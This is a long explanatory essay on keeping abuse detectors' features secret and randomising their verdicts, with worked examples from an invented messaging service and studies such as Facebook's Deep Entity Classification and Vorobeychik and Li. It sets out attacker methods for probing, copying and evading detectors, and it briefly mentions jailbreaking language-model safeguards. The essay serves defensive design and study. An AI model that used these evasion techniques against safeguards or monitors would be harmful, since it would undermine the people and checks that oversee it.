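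Operators may also have commercial reasons to keep features secret. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats commercial motives, such as protecting trade secrets from rivals, separately from security motives. An operator that hides its features for commercial reasons still needs evidence that doing so stops abuse.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, goes further and disputes Kerckhoffs's principle itself. He objects that standard definitions of security let attackers query the system but not the other way round. These definitions also treat the attacker as an "omnipotent programmer" who will find any attack that exists, although real attackers have limited skill and time. He proposes that defenders study their attackers, adapt to them, and make their own systems hard to understand.

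Pavlovic's argument is most relevant to abuse detection where it deals with attackers who have already got in. A fortress has to defend every wall because an attacker needs only one gap. Pavlovic argues that the advantage reverses once the attacker is inside, because the defender can recognise an intruder by a single marker and so the intruder has to conceal all of them. He compares this to the immune system, which identifies invading organisms by chemical markers. A spammer with an account is already inside, and secrecy helps because it is hard to conceal a marker without knowing what it is.

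Pavlovic supports this with a game about moving borders, which illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. He calls the game a very crude picture of security. Honest people sometimes show the same markers as abusers, which is a larger problem for a detector. Suppose the invented service has ten independent markers, each of which appears on 20% of abusive messages and 0.5% of honest ones. If it flags every message with at least one marker, it catches 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the abuse. It also flags 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, of honest messages, which is about 48,400 a day. More than four in five flagged messages would then be honest. A single marker is enough to flag a message only if it almost never appears on honest ones, and such markers are rare.

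### The case against it in 2026

The usual argument against obscurity is that it discourages people who look for flaws in order to report them. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, modelled this argument mathematically. Each player decides which system, if any, to examine for flaws. Good players report what they find so that the owner can fix it, and bad players exploit it. A closed system is harder to examine than an open one, and bad players usually gain more from a flaw than good players do.

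If several players examine the same system, each one's chance of finding the flaw first depends on skill. Player i's chance is

w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ))

where s is a player's skill and w is a function that increases with skill. Two equally skilled players therefore have a 50% chance each. Now suppose that closing the system adds $1,000 of work, that a researcher would gain $500 in reputation from finding a flaw, and that a fraudster would gain $10,000. The researcher stays away and the fraudster finds the flaw unopposed.

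Park and Park proved that whenever there are enough players, a good player is more likely to be first to find a flaw in an open system than in a closed one, and a bad player is less likely to be. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation where no player would gain by choosing differently. The proof requires that at least some good players can examine open systems at no cost.

The result is less convincing for a list of features than for ordinary software because it depends on reports leading to repairs. A programmer can remove a reported bug, but reporting one set of words that gets spam past a filter leaves countless other sets for spammers to find. There may also be few volunteers. Many people examine widely used software out of curiosity or for a reward, but few seem likely to test an advertisement against a spam filter unless they want to send it. An operator can still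 get some of the benefit of openness by inviting selected researchers to examine the detector under an agreement.

### How long a secret is likely to last

Barreno and colleagues set a condition for feature secrecy, that the same detector runs in few places. Meeting it involves a trade-off. A detector trained on data from many organisations learns about new attacks sooner, but anyone who can use one public copy can check whether an attack will pass all the others.

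The number of deployments matters because it multiplies the opportunities to discover the secret. So does the cost of trying again, and so does the extent to which attackers share their findings. A simple formula combines these. Let p be the chance that one probe reveals the feature, d the number of deployments, r the number of probes each receives per day, and s the share of all probes whose results reach a particular attacker. If the chance is the same for every probe, the secret lasts on average

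T = 1 / (p × d × r × s) days

before that attacker learns it. The table uses invented numbers, with p set to 1 in 100,000.

| Situation | Deployments | Probes per day at each | Share of results available | Average life of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation's own detector | 1 | 50 | 100% | 2,000 days |
| Widely sold detector, 100 groups that don't share | 1,000 | 50 | 1% | 200 days |
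| Same detector, attackers share everything | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 2 days |
| Same, but probes cost more and attackers make fewer | 1,000 | 5 | 100% | 20 days |

In the second row, one of the hundred groups will probably learn the secret within days, but any particular group needs 200 days on average. The secret therefore remains useful until the first group to learn it sells it. In practice, p rises over time because attackers use earlier results to choose better probes, so all four estimates are optimistic. Operators can't measure p directly, so the formula is more useful for comparing options than for producing estimates. For example, making probes ten times rarer helps as much as cutting the number of deployments to a tenth.

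A large public service may count as a single deployment, but it receives many probes. A detector in a browser runs on millions of devices, and attackers can probe it without limit, so its operator should treat its features as public from the day of release.

### A rule for choosing features

An operator can rarely tell when a secret has leaked, so it is safer to plan for leaks. A service should rely on a feature only for the detection it would still provide if attackers knew about it. The features worth hiding are those that are useful but easy for attackers to change, and the operator should treat any detection they add as temporary.

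For the invented service, the rule might give these results:

| Feature | Can outsiders discover it? | What evading it costs after disclosure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the message | Easily | Rewording | Assume it is known, and retrain often |
| Messages to strangers per hour | Easily | Sending more slowly or using more accounts | Rely on it to limit volume |
| An odd line break left by a spam program | Only by close study | One change to the program | Keep it secret and expect to lose it |
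| How long an account's contacts have been members | With some effort | Winning over many established users | Rely on it, even if it becomes public |

The sending rate is a reliable feature even though everyone can guess it, because it still slows spammers down after disclosure. The line break may be the most accurate of the four features today, but it could suddenly become useless if spammers learn about it.

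The operator can check how much a detector depends on its secret features by taking known abusive messages, giving those features the values that honest messages usually have, and running the detector again. If the catch rate falls from 95% to 70% on a service that receives 10,000 abusive messages a day, a leak could let through another 2,500 of them daily. If the service couldn't tolerate that, the operator should prioritise finding better features over tightening secrecy.

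### Facebook's costly features

Facebook's Deep Entity Classification is the best-documented example of a detector built from features that are hard for attackers to change. Xu and colleagues distinguish direct features, which describe the account itself, from deep features, which summarise the accounts, groups, devices and other items connected to it. An attacker can easily control how many friend requests a fake account sends, but it is much harder to control how many its friends send.

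The system computes more than 20,000 features for each account. It typically goes two steps out from the account, for example to friends of friends, and takes averages, percentiles and similar summaries. To limit computation, it samples at most 50 neighbours for each feature.

An attacker can change a direct feature, such as the account's stated age, in a few seconds, but such summaries are much harder to change. Suppose a fake account has 50 friends, all of them 20-day-old fakes, while the friends of a typical honest account have been members for 1,500 days. To raise the friends' average account age to 750 days, the attacker has to replace 25 of the fake friends with typical honest users, since (25 × 20 + 25 × 1,500) / 50 = 760. If one honest user in ten accepts a stranger's request, that takes 250 requests for each fake account, or 250,000 for a thousand accounts. About 225,000 of these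 would fail, and Xu and colleagues note that large numbers of rejected requests are easy to detect.

Facebook left direct features out of this detector. In an early experiment on spam, one feature, whether a user had posted a link, dominated the model, which then classified almost everyone who posted links as abusive. The feature was also easy to evade, because a spammer could put the web address inside a photo. Other Facebook systems use direct features to catch the simpler cases first.

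Xu and colleagues tested the detector on accounts that earlier systems had missed, comparing it with a model that used only direct features. For each model, they looked for a setting at which 95% of the accounts it flagged were really abusive. At that setting, the detector found half of the abusive accounts. The model with only direct features couldn't reach 95% at any setting.

In live use, abusive accounts made up an average of 3.8% of accounts over a month. The estimated share without the system was 5.2%, which adds back the accounts that only it had caught, so it had reduced abusive accounts by about 27%. Over the same month, at least 97% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, and Xu and colleagues saw no sign that it was missing more. Before the system launched, Facebook had reported attackers adapting to new detectors within hours, but after more than two years it had received no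 such reports about this one.

This is encouraging evidence that the features last, but it comes from Facebook's own engineers, and a month of measurements could miss a slow adaptation. The 27% is also not due to the features alone, because the system used a new training method that combined a small set of careful human labels with a much larger set of rough automatic ones. The full system found 50% of the abusive accounts in the same test, while a version with deep features but without the second stage of that training found only 22%.

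Features based on connections have drawbacks for honest people too. The system has less information about accounts with few connections, including those of many newcomers. An attacker might also try to get a victim flagged by befriending them with abusive accounts. Xu and colleagues reply that a single bad connection isn't enough to flag someone, that requests the victim ignores don't count, and that people can ask for a human review. The calculations took 0.7% of Facebook's computing capacity, but removing abusive accounts saved more than that. A smaller service with no network of contacts might find comparable features in payment histories or shared devices, but would have to test whether they are equally hard to change.

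### Holding features back to recognise evasion later

An operator can also leave some informative features out of the live detector, so that probing can't reveal their importance, and use them later to recognise inputs that got past it. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* proposed this in 2018 and also tested randomised verdicts.

In a simple example with two yes-or-no features, X1 and X2, honest inputs have the value 1 for both and abusive inputs have 0 for both. The live detector could pass an input when either feature is 1, when both are, or when X1 is 1 regardless of X2.

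| X1 | X2 | Either feature is enough | Both required | Only X1 used, X2 held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| 1 | 0 | Passed | Flagged | Passed, but X2 looks abusive |
| 0 | 1 | Passed | Flagged | Flagged |
| 1 | 1 | Passed | Passed | Passed, and looks honest |

If either feature alone is enough to pass the detector, three combinations get through. The operator can recover from (1, 0) by switching to X2 and from (0, 1) by switching to X1. The damaging choice is (1, 1), because the attack then looks exactly like honest use and no retraining on these two features can separate them. An attacker who picks among the three at random will choose (1, 1) one time in three. One who probes more patiently will notice that both features help and set both to 1.

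Requiring both features makes evasion harder to find, but any evasion that succeeds must be (1, 1). The 2018 study therefore describes very strict detectors as a poor strategy, although its results are mixed. A strict detector cut the share of attack inputs that passed from 99% to 4% on artificial data with ten features, but only from 99% to 88% on the mouse-movement data. An operator might reasonably prefer a 4% evasion rate to a 99% rate, even if the 4% is harder to recover from.

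With X2 held back, changing it never affects the verdict, so attackers cannot learn that it matters, however many probes they send. The operator can later spot evasions in which X2 is 0, which will be half of them if attackers set X2 at random and all of them if they leave it at its usual abusive value. The method fails against attackers who guess that X2 is important, or who imitate honest inputs so thoroughly that they set X2 correctly without knowing that it matters.

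To test this on larger problems, the researchers removed a random half of the features from the live detector. They simulated an attacker who trained several models on the results of its probes and kept only the inputs that nearly all of them classified as honest. To judge whether the operator could recognise the evasions, they trained 50 more models on the original data, each with a random half of all the features. An evasion counted as recognisable if between a quarter and three quarters of these 50 models classified it as honest.

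| Data | Accuracy: all features → half held back | Share of evasions that divided the models: all features → half held back | Attack inputs that also passed a detector using only the held-back features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100% → 100% | 0.01 → 0.17 | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 100% → 100% | 0.002 → 0.08 | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 93.1% → 89.4% | 0.19 → 0.56 | 47% |
| Handwritten 0 and 8 | 97.1% → 95.1% | 0.22 → 0.65 | 32% |
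| Handwritten 1 and 7 | 99.5% → 94.9% | 0.16 → 0.52 | 32% |

About 99% of the attack inputs passed the live detector whether or not it used all the features. On the phishing data, leaving some features out of the live detector raised the share of attack inputs that looked suspicious afterwards from 19% to 56%. On the mouse-movement data, the share reached only 8%, so the operator would still have had little warning.

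The last column shows how well the held-back features would work as a replacement. If the operator of the phishing detector switched to them after an attack, 47% of the existing attack inputs would still pass. Attackers could then start probing the new detector, so each held-back feature can be used this way only once.

Hiding features lowers accuracy from the first day. Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.4%, so errors rose from 6.9% to 10.6% of inputs, an increase of more than half. Holding back fewer features, or ones that largely duplicate those in use, should reduce accuracy less. The researchers chose the hidden features at random and did not look for the best selection.

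They also did not report how many honest inputs the models would disagree on. In the invented service, 500 abusive messages get past the detector each day. If 56% of them looked suspicious, that would be 280 messages. If 1% of the honest messages that pass also looked suspicious, that would add another 9,850. The operator could not block all of these automatically, but could watch for a sudden increase and have people check a sample. Blocking them would also expose the held-back features to probing, since attackers would see the result and could start testing for the cause.

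According to the study, this approach does not conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the live detector does not use the hidden features. That is fair as far as the live detector is concerned, since it would catch as much as before if attackers learned which features were hidden. The operator would lose only the warning and the reserve that those features provided. But a service that holds features back accepts more errors every day in exchange for a faster recovery, and nearly all of the simulated attacks still got through at first, so the method helps a service recover from evasion but does not prevent it.

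## Randomising the verdict

Unlike holding features back, randomising the verdict makes the live detector harder to probe. The same message may pass today and fail tomorrow, so a spammer who edits a message and sees it get through can't tell whether the edit worked or the message passed by chance. But randomising also overturns some correct decisions, including some about honest messages.

An operator can add noise near the threshold, pick one of several detectors at random for each message, change detectors on a schedule, or train the detector on a secret, randomly chosen set of features.

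### Noise near the threshold

In the simplest design, the detector computes its score as usual but chooses the verdict at random only when the score is close to the threshold.

Suppose the invented service flags scores above 60, and starts tossing a coin for scores between 55 and 65. On an average day, 4,000 messages fall in this band:

| Score | Honest messages | Abusive messages |
|---|---|---|
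| 55 to 60 | 1,700 | 300 |
| 60 to 65 | 800 | 1,200 |

With a fixed threshold, the detector wrongly flags 800 of these messages and misses 300. With the coin toss, it flags half of the honest messages in the band (1,250) and passes half of the abusive ones (750). Across the whole service, false positives rise by 9%, from 4,950 to 5,400 a day. Missed abuse nearly doubles, from 500 to 950, before any attacker has adapted. A narrower band would add fewer errors but mislead fewer probes.

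Chen, Tondi and colleagues object in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) that noise near the boundary only increases the effort an attacker needs. If verdicts were random between 250 and 350 strangers an hour, the spammer who used ten probes to find the service's limit of 300 might end the search anywhere in that range. But an account that writes to 240 strangers an hour always passes, so the spammer can avoid the noise by giving up a fifth of the sending rate. A fraudster whose payment request has to stay close to its original wording may not be able to move far enough from the boundary to do the same.

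*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* tested a version in which 50 models vote on each input, and the share voting "legitimate" becomes the input's probability of passing. Over five datasets, this lowered the share of attack inputs that passed by an average of 22.9%, but attackers who repeated each probe undid most of this reduction.

### Drawing one of several detectors for each input

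An operator can also train several detectors on different examples or features, assign each a probability, and pick one at random with those probabilities for each message. The error rate is the weighted average of the individual rates. Picking with equal probability between two detectors with error rates of 6% and 4% gives an error rate of 5%, which is worse than always using the better one.

The operator may also lose the benefit of combining detectors. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008) note in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* that many spam filters add up scores from separate modules, and that such combinations can be more accurate than a single classifier. Their design keeps the combination and randomises each module's weight.

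A small game illustrates the benefit of randomising. An attacker gains 5 points if a message gets through but loses points for changing it. A small change loses the attacker 3 points and gets past boundary A only. A large change loses 6 points and gets past both A and B. The service uses each boundary half the time.

| Attacker's choice | Net gain against A | Net gain against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
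| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small change | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Large change | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An attacker who knew the service was using A would make the small change and succeed, but one who knows only the odds does best by giving up, even when the service is using A.

The outcome depends on how much success is worth to the attacker. If it is worth 7 instead of 5, the small change brings an average net gain of 0.5 and the large change a net gain of 1. The attacker then makes the large change and gets past both boundaries, so randomising makes the attack take more effort but doesn't stop it.

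Biggio and colleagues tried the idea on SpamAssassin, a spam filter that adds up scores from 619 rules. They used a public collection of about 75,000 emails, two-thirds of them spam. They prepared 100 sets of weights, each trained on 1,000 randomly drawn emails, and gave each set an equal chance of being used. The simulated attacker knew all 100 sets but not which one was active. According to *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach*, this made the filter harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues deliberately kept the training samples small, because larger ones would have produced more accurate weights but less variety. They warn that too much randomness can select detectors so poor that the advantage disappears.

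### Changing detectors on a schedule

An operator can also keep one detector in use for a period and then switch, instead of drawing one for every message. Richard Colbaugh and Kristin Glass developed this "moving target" defence in work that includes *Predictive Moving Target Defense* (2012). They reported that their methods outperformed standard techniques on large cybersecurity datasets. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach* describes their design, in which the operator divides the features into several subsets, trains one detector on each, and uses a scheduling rule to choose among them. A uniformly random schedule gave the best protection against an attacker who adapts.

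Dividing the features among detectors can increase errors, because each detector uses only some of them. Leaving out half of the features raised the phishing detector's errors by more than half, and with four subsets each detector would have only a quarter of the features.

Switching detectors on a schedule, rather than drawing one afresh for every message, gives an honest sender who tries again a consistent answer until the next switch. But attackers can exploit the same stability. Suppose finding an evasion takes 1,000 probes and an attacker can safely send 200 a day. If the service switches detectors weekly, the attacker needs five days to find the evasion and has two days to use it. With daily switches, the detector changes before the attacker can find one. However, if the service rotates among the same four detectors, the attacker can resume studying each one whenever it returns. An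 evasion that works against only one of the four will still work about a quarter of the time, so the operator also needs to keep training new detectors.

### Selecting features with a secret key

Chen and colleagues proposed training a detector on a random subset of the available features and treating that subset as a secret key. The operator can replace the key by choosing a new subset and retraining.

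They tested this on detectors for two kinds of image manipulation: contrast adjustment and median filtering, which smooths the image. They computed 686 features that describe how neighbouring pixels differ, trained the detectors on 1,400 photographs and tested them on 600 others. With all the features, the detectors made no errors on ordinary test images, but small changes to the pixels defeated them every time.

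The simulated attacker knew the full list of features, the type of detector and the training images, but not which features were in use. The attacker therefore designed its attack for a detector that used every feature on the list. The results below are averages over 100 random selections of features.

| Manipulation | Missed with 20 features, no attack | Missed with all 686 features, under attack | Missed with 20 features, under attack |
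|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast adjustment | 1.3% | 100% | 36–55% |
| Median filtering | 0% | 100% | 29–59% |

The ranges depend on how far past the boundary the attacker pushed each image. False alarms stayed close to zero even with ten features, so this defence reduced accuracy very little.

That result depends on having many overlapping features. In the researchers' simplified mathematical model, z is the distance between a class's average score and the threshold, measured in standard deviations. Using a subset reduces it to

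z(subset) = √η × z

where η is the share of the detector's separating power that the subset keeps. If the features are independent and equally useful, a quarter of them gives η = 0.25, which halves z. A detector with z = 4 makes about 3 errors in 100,000. With a quarter of its features, z falls to 2 and the error rate rises to 2.3%.

In the same model, an attacker can make up for not knowing the key by making larger changes, provided the features are independent. Moving an input 20% further than the full detector's boundary requires almost always defeats the full detector, but defeats the one with a quarter of the features about 68% of the time. Moving it twice as far as required defeats the smaller detector 98% of the time. Larger changes help much less when the features are correlated, because the best way to change all the features together may be a poor way to change the subset the detector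 uses.

There are more than 10³⁸ ways to choose 20 features from 686, about as many as there are 127-bit keys. The operator can therefore replace a leaked selection without inventing new features, which partly answers the objection that a detector's secrets don't behave like keys. But a message encrypted with one key can't be read with another, whereas attacks aimed at the wrong set of features still succeeded 29% to 59% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the risk of failure may still deter an attacker who needs to be certain of success.

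They also tested an attacker who knew about the random selection and targeted the average of 50 or 100 detectors with different subsets of features. This worked about as well as attacking the full detector, so knowing the method gave little advantage. However, they assumed that the attacker could not query the detector. An attacker with an account on a public service can, and a substitute model trained on the verdicts may work without identifying the chosen features. An operator who uses this defence on a shared channel therefore needs to change the key regularly and can't rely on the success rates in the table.

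### Copying a detector from its verdicts

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) studies how well an attacker can copy a detector from its verdicts, first without randomness and then with it.

They call a family of detectors *efficiently learnable* if some method can get within any chosen margin ε of the family's lowest possible error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. The time and number of examples the method needs must grow no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε and 1/δ. They prove that if the owner can learn a detector efficiently, an attacker who sees its verdicts can efficiently copy it as precisely as desired.

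In the proof, the owner learns from inputs labelled "abusive" or "legitimate". The attacker collects similar inputs, labels them with the detector's verdicts, and runs the same learning method. Even the best detector in the family may make errors on the owner's task, but one member of the family, the owner's detector, makes none on the attacker's task because its verdicts are the labels. A method that gets within ε of the best possible result therefore gets within ε of a perfect copy.

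Unlike earlier results by Nelson and colleagues, this theorem does not require either the flagged or the passed inputs to form a convex region. Vorobeychik and Li conclude that copying a detector is easy in practice, because its owner needs an efficient learning method to build it.

That conclusion needs some caution because the theorem measures precision over ordinary traffic, most of which is honest. The invented service flags only 1.4% of its messages, so a useless substitute that passes everything would agree with it 98.6% of the time. An attacker who wants to learn which abusive messages pass needs a much smaller ε and therefore more probes.

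### How randomness spoils the copy

Now suppose that an operator has two detectors, A and B, and draws A with probability p. Let D be the share of inputs on which they disagree. An attacker who learns from a long series of verdicts can do no better than copy whichever detector the service uses more often. The copy is right wherever A and B agree. Where they disagree, it is wrong whenever the service draws the other detector. The attacker's imitation error is therefore

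D × min(p, 1 − p)

For example, suppose that A errs on 6% of inputs, B errs on 4%, and they disagree on 8%:

| Share of inputs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | Right | Right |
| 5% | Wrong | Right |
| 3% | Right | Wrong |
| 1% | Wrong | Wrong |

With an even split, the attacker's copy errs on 8% × 0.5 = 4% of inputs. The operator's error rate rises from 4% with B alone to 5%.

For mixtures of more than two detectors, Vorobeychik and Li prove only an upper limit on the attacker's error, because another model may imitate the mixture better than any one of its detectors does.

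The formula also shows a limit on what randomness can achieve. With yes-or-no verdicts, two detectors can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so D can't exceed the sum of their error rates. With an even split, the attacker's imitation error therefore can't exceed the operator's own error rate. For example, if two detectors each err on 1% of inputs, they disagree on at most 2%, and the attacker's imitation error is at most 1%.

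Vorobeychik and Li tested these results on the Enron emails, a public collection often used to study spam filters. They trained one filter with naive Bayes and another with a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest possible gap. A simulated attacker then trained the same type of model on a sample of each filter's verdicts. The copies largely behaved as the theorem predicts, especially with the SVM, which was the more effective learning method. A more effective method helps the attacker copy the filter as well as helping the defender recognise spam.

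They then split the features in half, trained a filter on each half, and chose between the two filters at random with equal probability. This could make the attacker's copy considerably less accurate. The advantage faded as the defender used more training examples, because both filters became more accurate and so more alike. The experiment measured how well the attacker copied the filters but did not test whether edited spam got through. The attacker also used the same learning method as the defender, which a real attacker would have to guess.

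### An even split or the better detector alone

The operator has to weigh the attacker's confusion against the loss of accuracy. Vorobeychik and Li give the first a weight β between 0 and 1 and choose p to maximise

β × (attacker's imitation error) − (1 − β) × (operator's error rate)

One might expect the best p to move gradually from an even split towards the better detector as its lead grows. Randomised schedules for airport police patrols tend to behave this way. Here the best choice jumps from one extreme to the other. For the example above, the values are:

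| Probability of drawing A | Attacker's imitation error | Operator's error rate | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (B alone) | 0% | 4% | −2.00 | **−3.60** |
| 0.25 | 2% | 4.5% | −1.25 | −3.85 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 5% | **−0.50** | −4.10 |
| 0.75 | 2% | 5.5% | −1.75 | −4.75 |
| 1 (A alone) | 0% | 6% | −3.00 | −5.40 |

As p, the probability of using the worse detector A, rises from 0 to 0.5, the error rates of the operator and the attacker's copy both rise linearly. Equal increases in p within this range therefore bring the same trade-off, so either all of them are worthwhile or none is. Above 0.5, the attacker's copy improves while the operator's accuracy keeps falling, so the operator should never use the worse detector more than half the time.

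The even split is best when

β × D > (1 − β) × (A's error rate − B's error rate)

With β = 0.5, the left side is 4 percentage points and the right side is 1, which favours the split. With β = 0.1, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 1.8, which favours B alone. The two sides are equal at β = 0.2.

An operator can estimate D and the error rates from past traffic, but β has no obvious value. It sets how much weight to give to misleading the attacker, but doesn't specify how much abuse an inaccurate copy prevents. Vorobeychik and Li therefore went on to model the attacks themselves, and found that the best choice depends mainly on whether the attacks are targeted.

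### Why targeted attackers suffer more

In the model of a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that evades one of the two detectors. If the service draws that detector, the attack succeeds. If it draws the other one, the attack succeeds only if the two agree on the input, which has probability 1 − D. The attacker does best by aiming at whichever detector the service uses more often, so the service does best by using both equally. The attack then succeeds with probability

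1 − D/2

The detectors' error rates do not affect the choice, because the attacker has already found an input that the chosen detector misses. In the example, randomising reduces the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 96%. Reducing it to 75% would require detectors that disagree on half of all inputs, so their error rates would add up to at least 50%. In this model, the more accurate two detectors are, the less randomising between them helps. Vorobeychik and Li do not recommend using bad detectors, and regard the result as a limitation of considering only targeted attacks.

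The image experiment suggests that this is too pessimistic in some cases. Chen and colleagues' detectors with 20 features and with all 686 almost always agreed on ordinary images, so D was close to zero. Under the model, nearly every attack that beat the full detector would also get past the smaller one, but only 29% to 59% did. The model assumes that detectors disagree on attack inputs as often as on ordinary ones, but attackers choose unusual inputs. An operator considering this defence should therefore craft evasions against one detector and measure how many also get past the other, instead of relying on D.

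The spammer with forty versions of an advertisement has more ways to get round a random choice of detector. Suppose one version passes both detectors, two pass only A and two pass only B. Either detector alone lets three versions through. If the system chooses between A and B with equal probability, one version always gets through and four get through half the time, so the average is still three. The spammer can also concentrate on the version that always passes.

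Vorobeychik and Li's simplest model of an indiscriminate attack assumes that it makes the detector fail on a fixed share f of inputs, whichever detector the service uses. The total error rate is then

f + (1 − f) × (operator's ordinary error rate)

If f is 30%, using B alone gives 30% + 70% × 4% = 32.8%, while an even split gives 33.5%. Randomising doesn't reduce the first term, and it increases the second.

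Randomising can still help if the better detector is easier to manipulate. If the attacker always targets whichever detector is used more, using both equally may lead the attacker to target the one that is harder to manipulate. Vorobeychik and Li expect the two to be about equally easy to manipulate in most real cases. The case for randomising is stronger in a more complex model, where the attacker can partly tell which inputs the detector classified correctly, but using the better detector alone is still usually best.

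Vorobeychik and Li treat ordinary spam as closer to an indiscriminate attack and spear phishing, which aims deceptive messages at chosen individuals, as closer to a targeted one. The invented service might therefore randomise its verdicts on payment requests, where attacks are often targeted, and use only its most accurate detector for advertisements.

### Newer proposals

Attackers use randomness too. Biggio, Pillai and Roli (2017) note in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* that malware authors insert random strings into their code to hide known attacks.

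Researchers still propose randomised defences, including *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which is meant to protect neural networks from attackers who can see the networks' scores. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* includes a preliminary finding from Anthropic that choosing at random between two similar classifiers may make a language model's safeguards more robust, even if each classifier is vulnerable by itself.

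*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) analyses a randomised version of its method because the mathematics is simpler, but recommends a fixed version for practical use. Repeated queries would expose the randomised version, and giving different answers to the same input is generally undesirable.

A compromise is to make the draw depend on the input and a secret seed. Outsiders can't predict the result, but the same input always gets the same answer. *ADS-C* (2026), a method to prevent attackers from copying a classifier, uses a fixed seed in this way for part of its defence. On the invented service, this would stop a spammer from learning the odds by resending the same message. But an honest sender whose message lost the draw could never get it through by resending it unchanged.

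## How repeated probes defeat randomised verdicts

Attackers can send a message many times and count how often it passes, which removes most of the noise from randomised verdicts. They can also keep sending a message that the detector usually blocks until one copy gets through.

### Measuring the pass rate

Attackers can soon find out that verdicts are random by submitting the same input repeatedly. If the input's pass rate (the probability that it gets through on one try) is one half, it takes three probes on average to see both verdicts, because the first shows one of them and each later probe has an even chance of showing the other. *Dashed Line Defense* gives an average of five, which is too high, but it is right that the test takes few probes.

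Measuring the pass rate takes longer. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether an input's pass rate is a or a lower value, b. If the true rate is p, the share of passes in n repeats has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The attacker picks a cut-off between a and b. For a 5% chance of error either way, the cut-off must be 1.645 standard deviations from both, which requires

n = 1.645² × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b)))² / (a − b)²

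| Pass rates to tell apart | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| 95% and 60% | 12 |
| 60% and 40% | 65 |
| 55% and 45% | 268 |
| 52% and 48% | 1,689 |

The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation for the first row gives 14. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of probes needed, so small gaps take many probes to detect. But attackers rarely need to detect them, because they want inputs that pass reliably and lose little by throwing away a good one.

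An attacker can keep only the inputs that pass five probes out of five. An input with a 95% pass rate passes all five 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, and one with a 60% pass rate does so 0.6⁵ = 8% of the time. An attacker who stops at the first refusal uses an average of 4.5 probes on the better input and 2.3 on the worse one.

This rule also works against noise near a threshold. The invented service in the earlier example limited accounts to contacting 300 strangers an hour and gave random verdicts between 250 and 350. A spammer who halves the search range at each step, and accepts a rate only after five passes in a row, needs at most 50 probes instead of ten. A rate inside the random band passes all five times only 3% of the time, so the search will probably end just below 250, where the account always passes.

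Randomising can reveal more than a fixed verdict would. If the chance of passing depends on the score, an attacker can estimate the score by repeating a probe and measuring how often it passes. With 100 repeats, the estimated pass rate is within ten percentage points of the true rate at least 95% of the time. A fixed detector gives the same one-bit answer every time, so an operator who has removed scores from the interface may expose them again by randomising.

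### What averaging costs an attacker

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* tested the five-out-of-five rule in 2018 on the detector described earlier, which drew each verdict at random in proportion to the votes of 50 models. The 22.9% average drop in successful attacks was for an attacker that believed every verdict, so random passes led it to build attacks on inputs that most of the models would have flagged. A second attacker sent each probe five times and counted it as a pass only if all five copies got through. This restored 16.7%, which left the attack within 5.1% of its success against a similar group of models that used a fixed majority vote.

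Repeating probes worked because inputs near the honest examples passed consistently, while inputs the models disagreed on got mixed verdicts. The attacker could use this randomness to find the inputs most likely to pass. But it needed up to five times as many probes, and the experiment did not penalise it for probes the detector flagged.

Averaging also helps attackers who want to copy a detector. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) considers a detector that replaces its usual verdict with the opposite one with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below one half. Suppose an attacker could copy the fixed version with q probes. By repeating each probe and taking the majority verdict, the attacker can copy the random version with

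8 / (1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

probes, where δ is the extra chance of failure the attacker accepts. The number grows without limit as ρ approaches one half, but a detector that reversed nearly half its verdicts would be useless to honest people.

In practice, attackers can succeed with far fewer probes than the formula allows. Copying a linear model with 64 features took the researchers 900 probes without noise, and 36,546 when the model reversed 40% of its verdicts. With δ at 5%, the formula would have allowed about 1.8 million. Their method saved probes by combining the noisy verdicts more efficiently than a separate vote on each input. At Amazon's price at the time, the noise raised the cost of copying the model from $0.09 to $3.65. For a spammer, the extra flagged probes would matter far more than the extra $3.56.

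Noise that varies with the input is harder to remove, because the majority verdict may be wrong where the noise is strongest. When the researchers drew a new linear model for each probe, the fastest copying methods failed, but a simpler method that learned from randomly chosen probes still worked.

### Getting through once

An attacker who needs only one success doesn't have to learn anything about the detector. If an input has pass rate p, the chance that at least one of n copies gets through is

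1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Pass rate | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 60 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A fixed detector that blocks an input blocks it all 60 times. This attack doesn't need feedback, since a fraudster can send 60 copies of a payment request and wait to see whether any money arrives.

Retrying removes most of the benefit that Vorobeychik and Li found in mixing two detectors against targeted attacks. In the earlier example of two detectors that disagree on 8% of inputs, an attacker's single try succeeds 96% of the time. Five tries with the same input all fail only if the detectors disagree on it and the service picks the detector that catches it on every try, so the chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.08/2⁵, or 99.75%.

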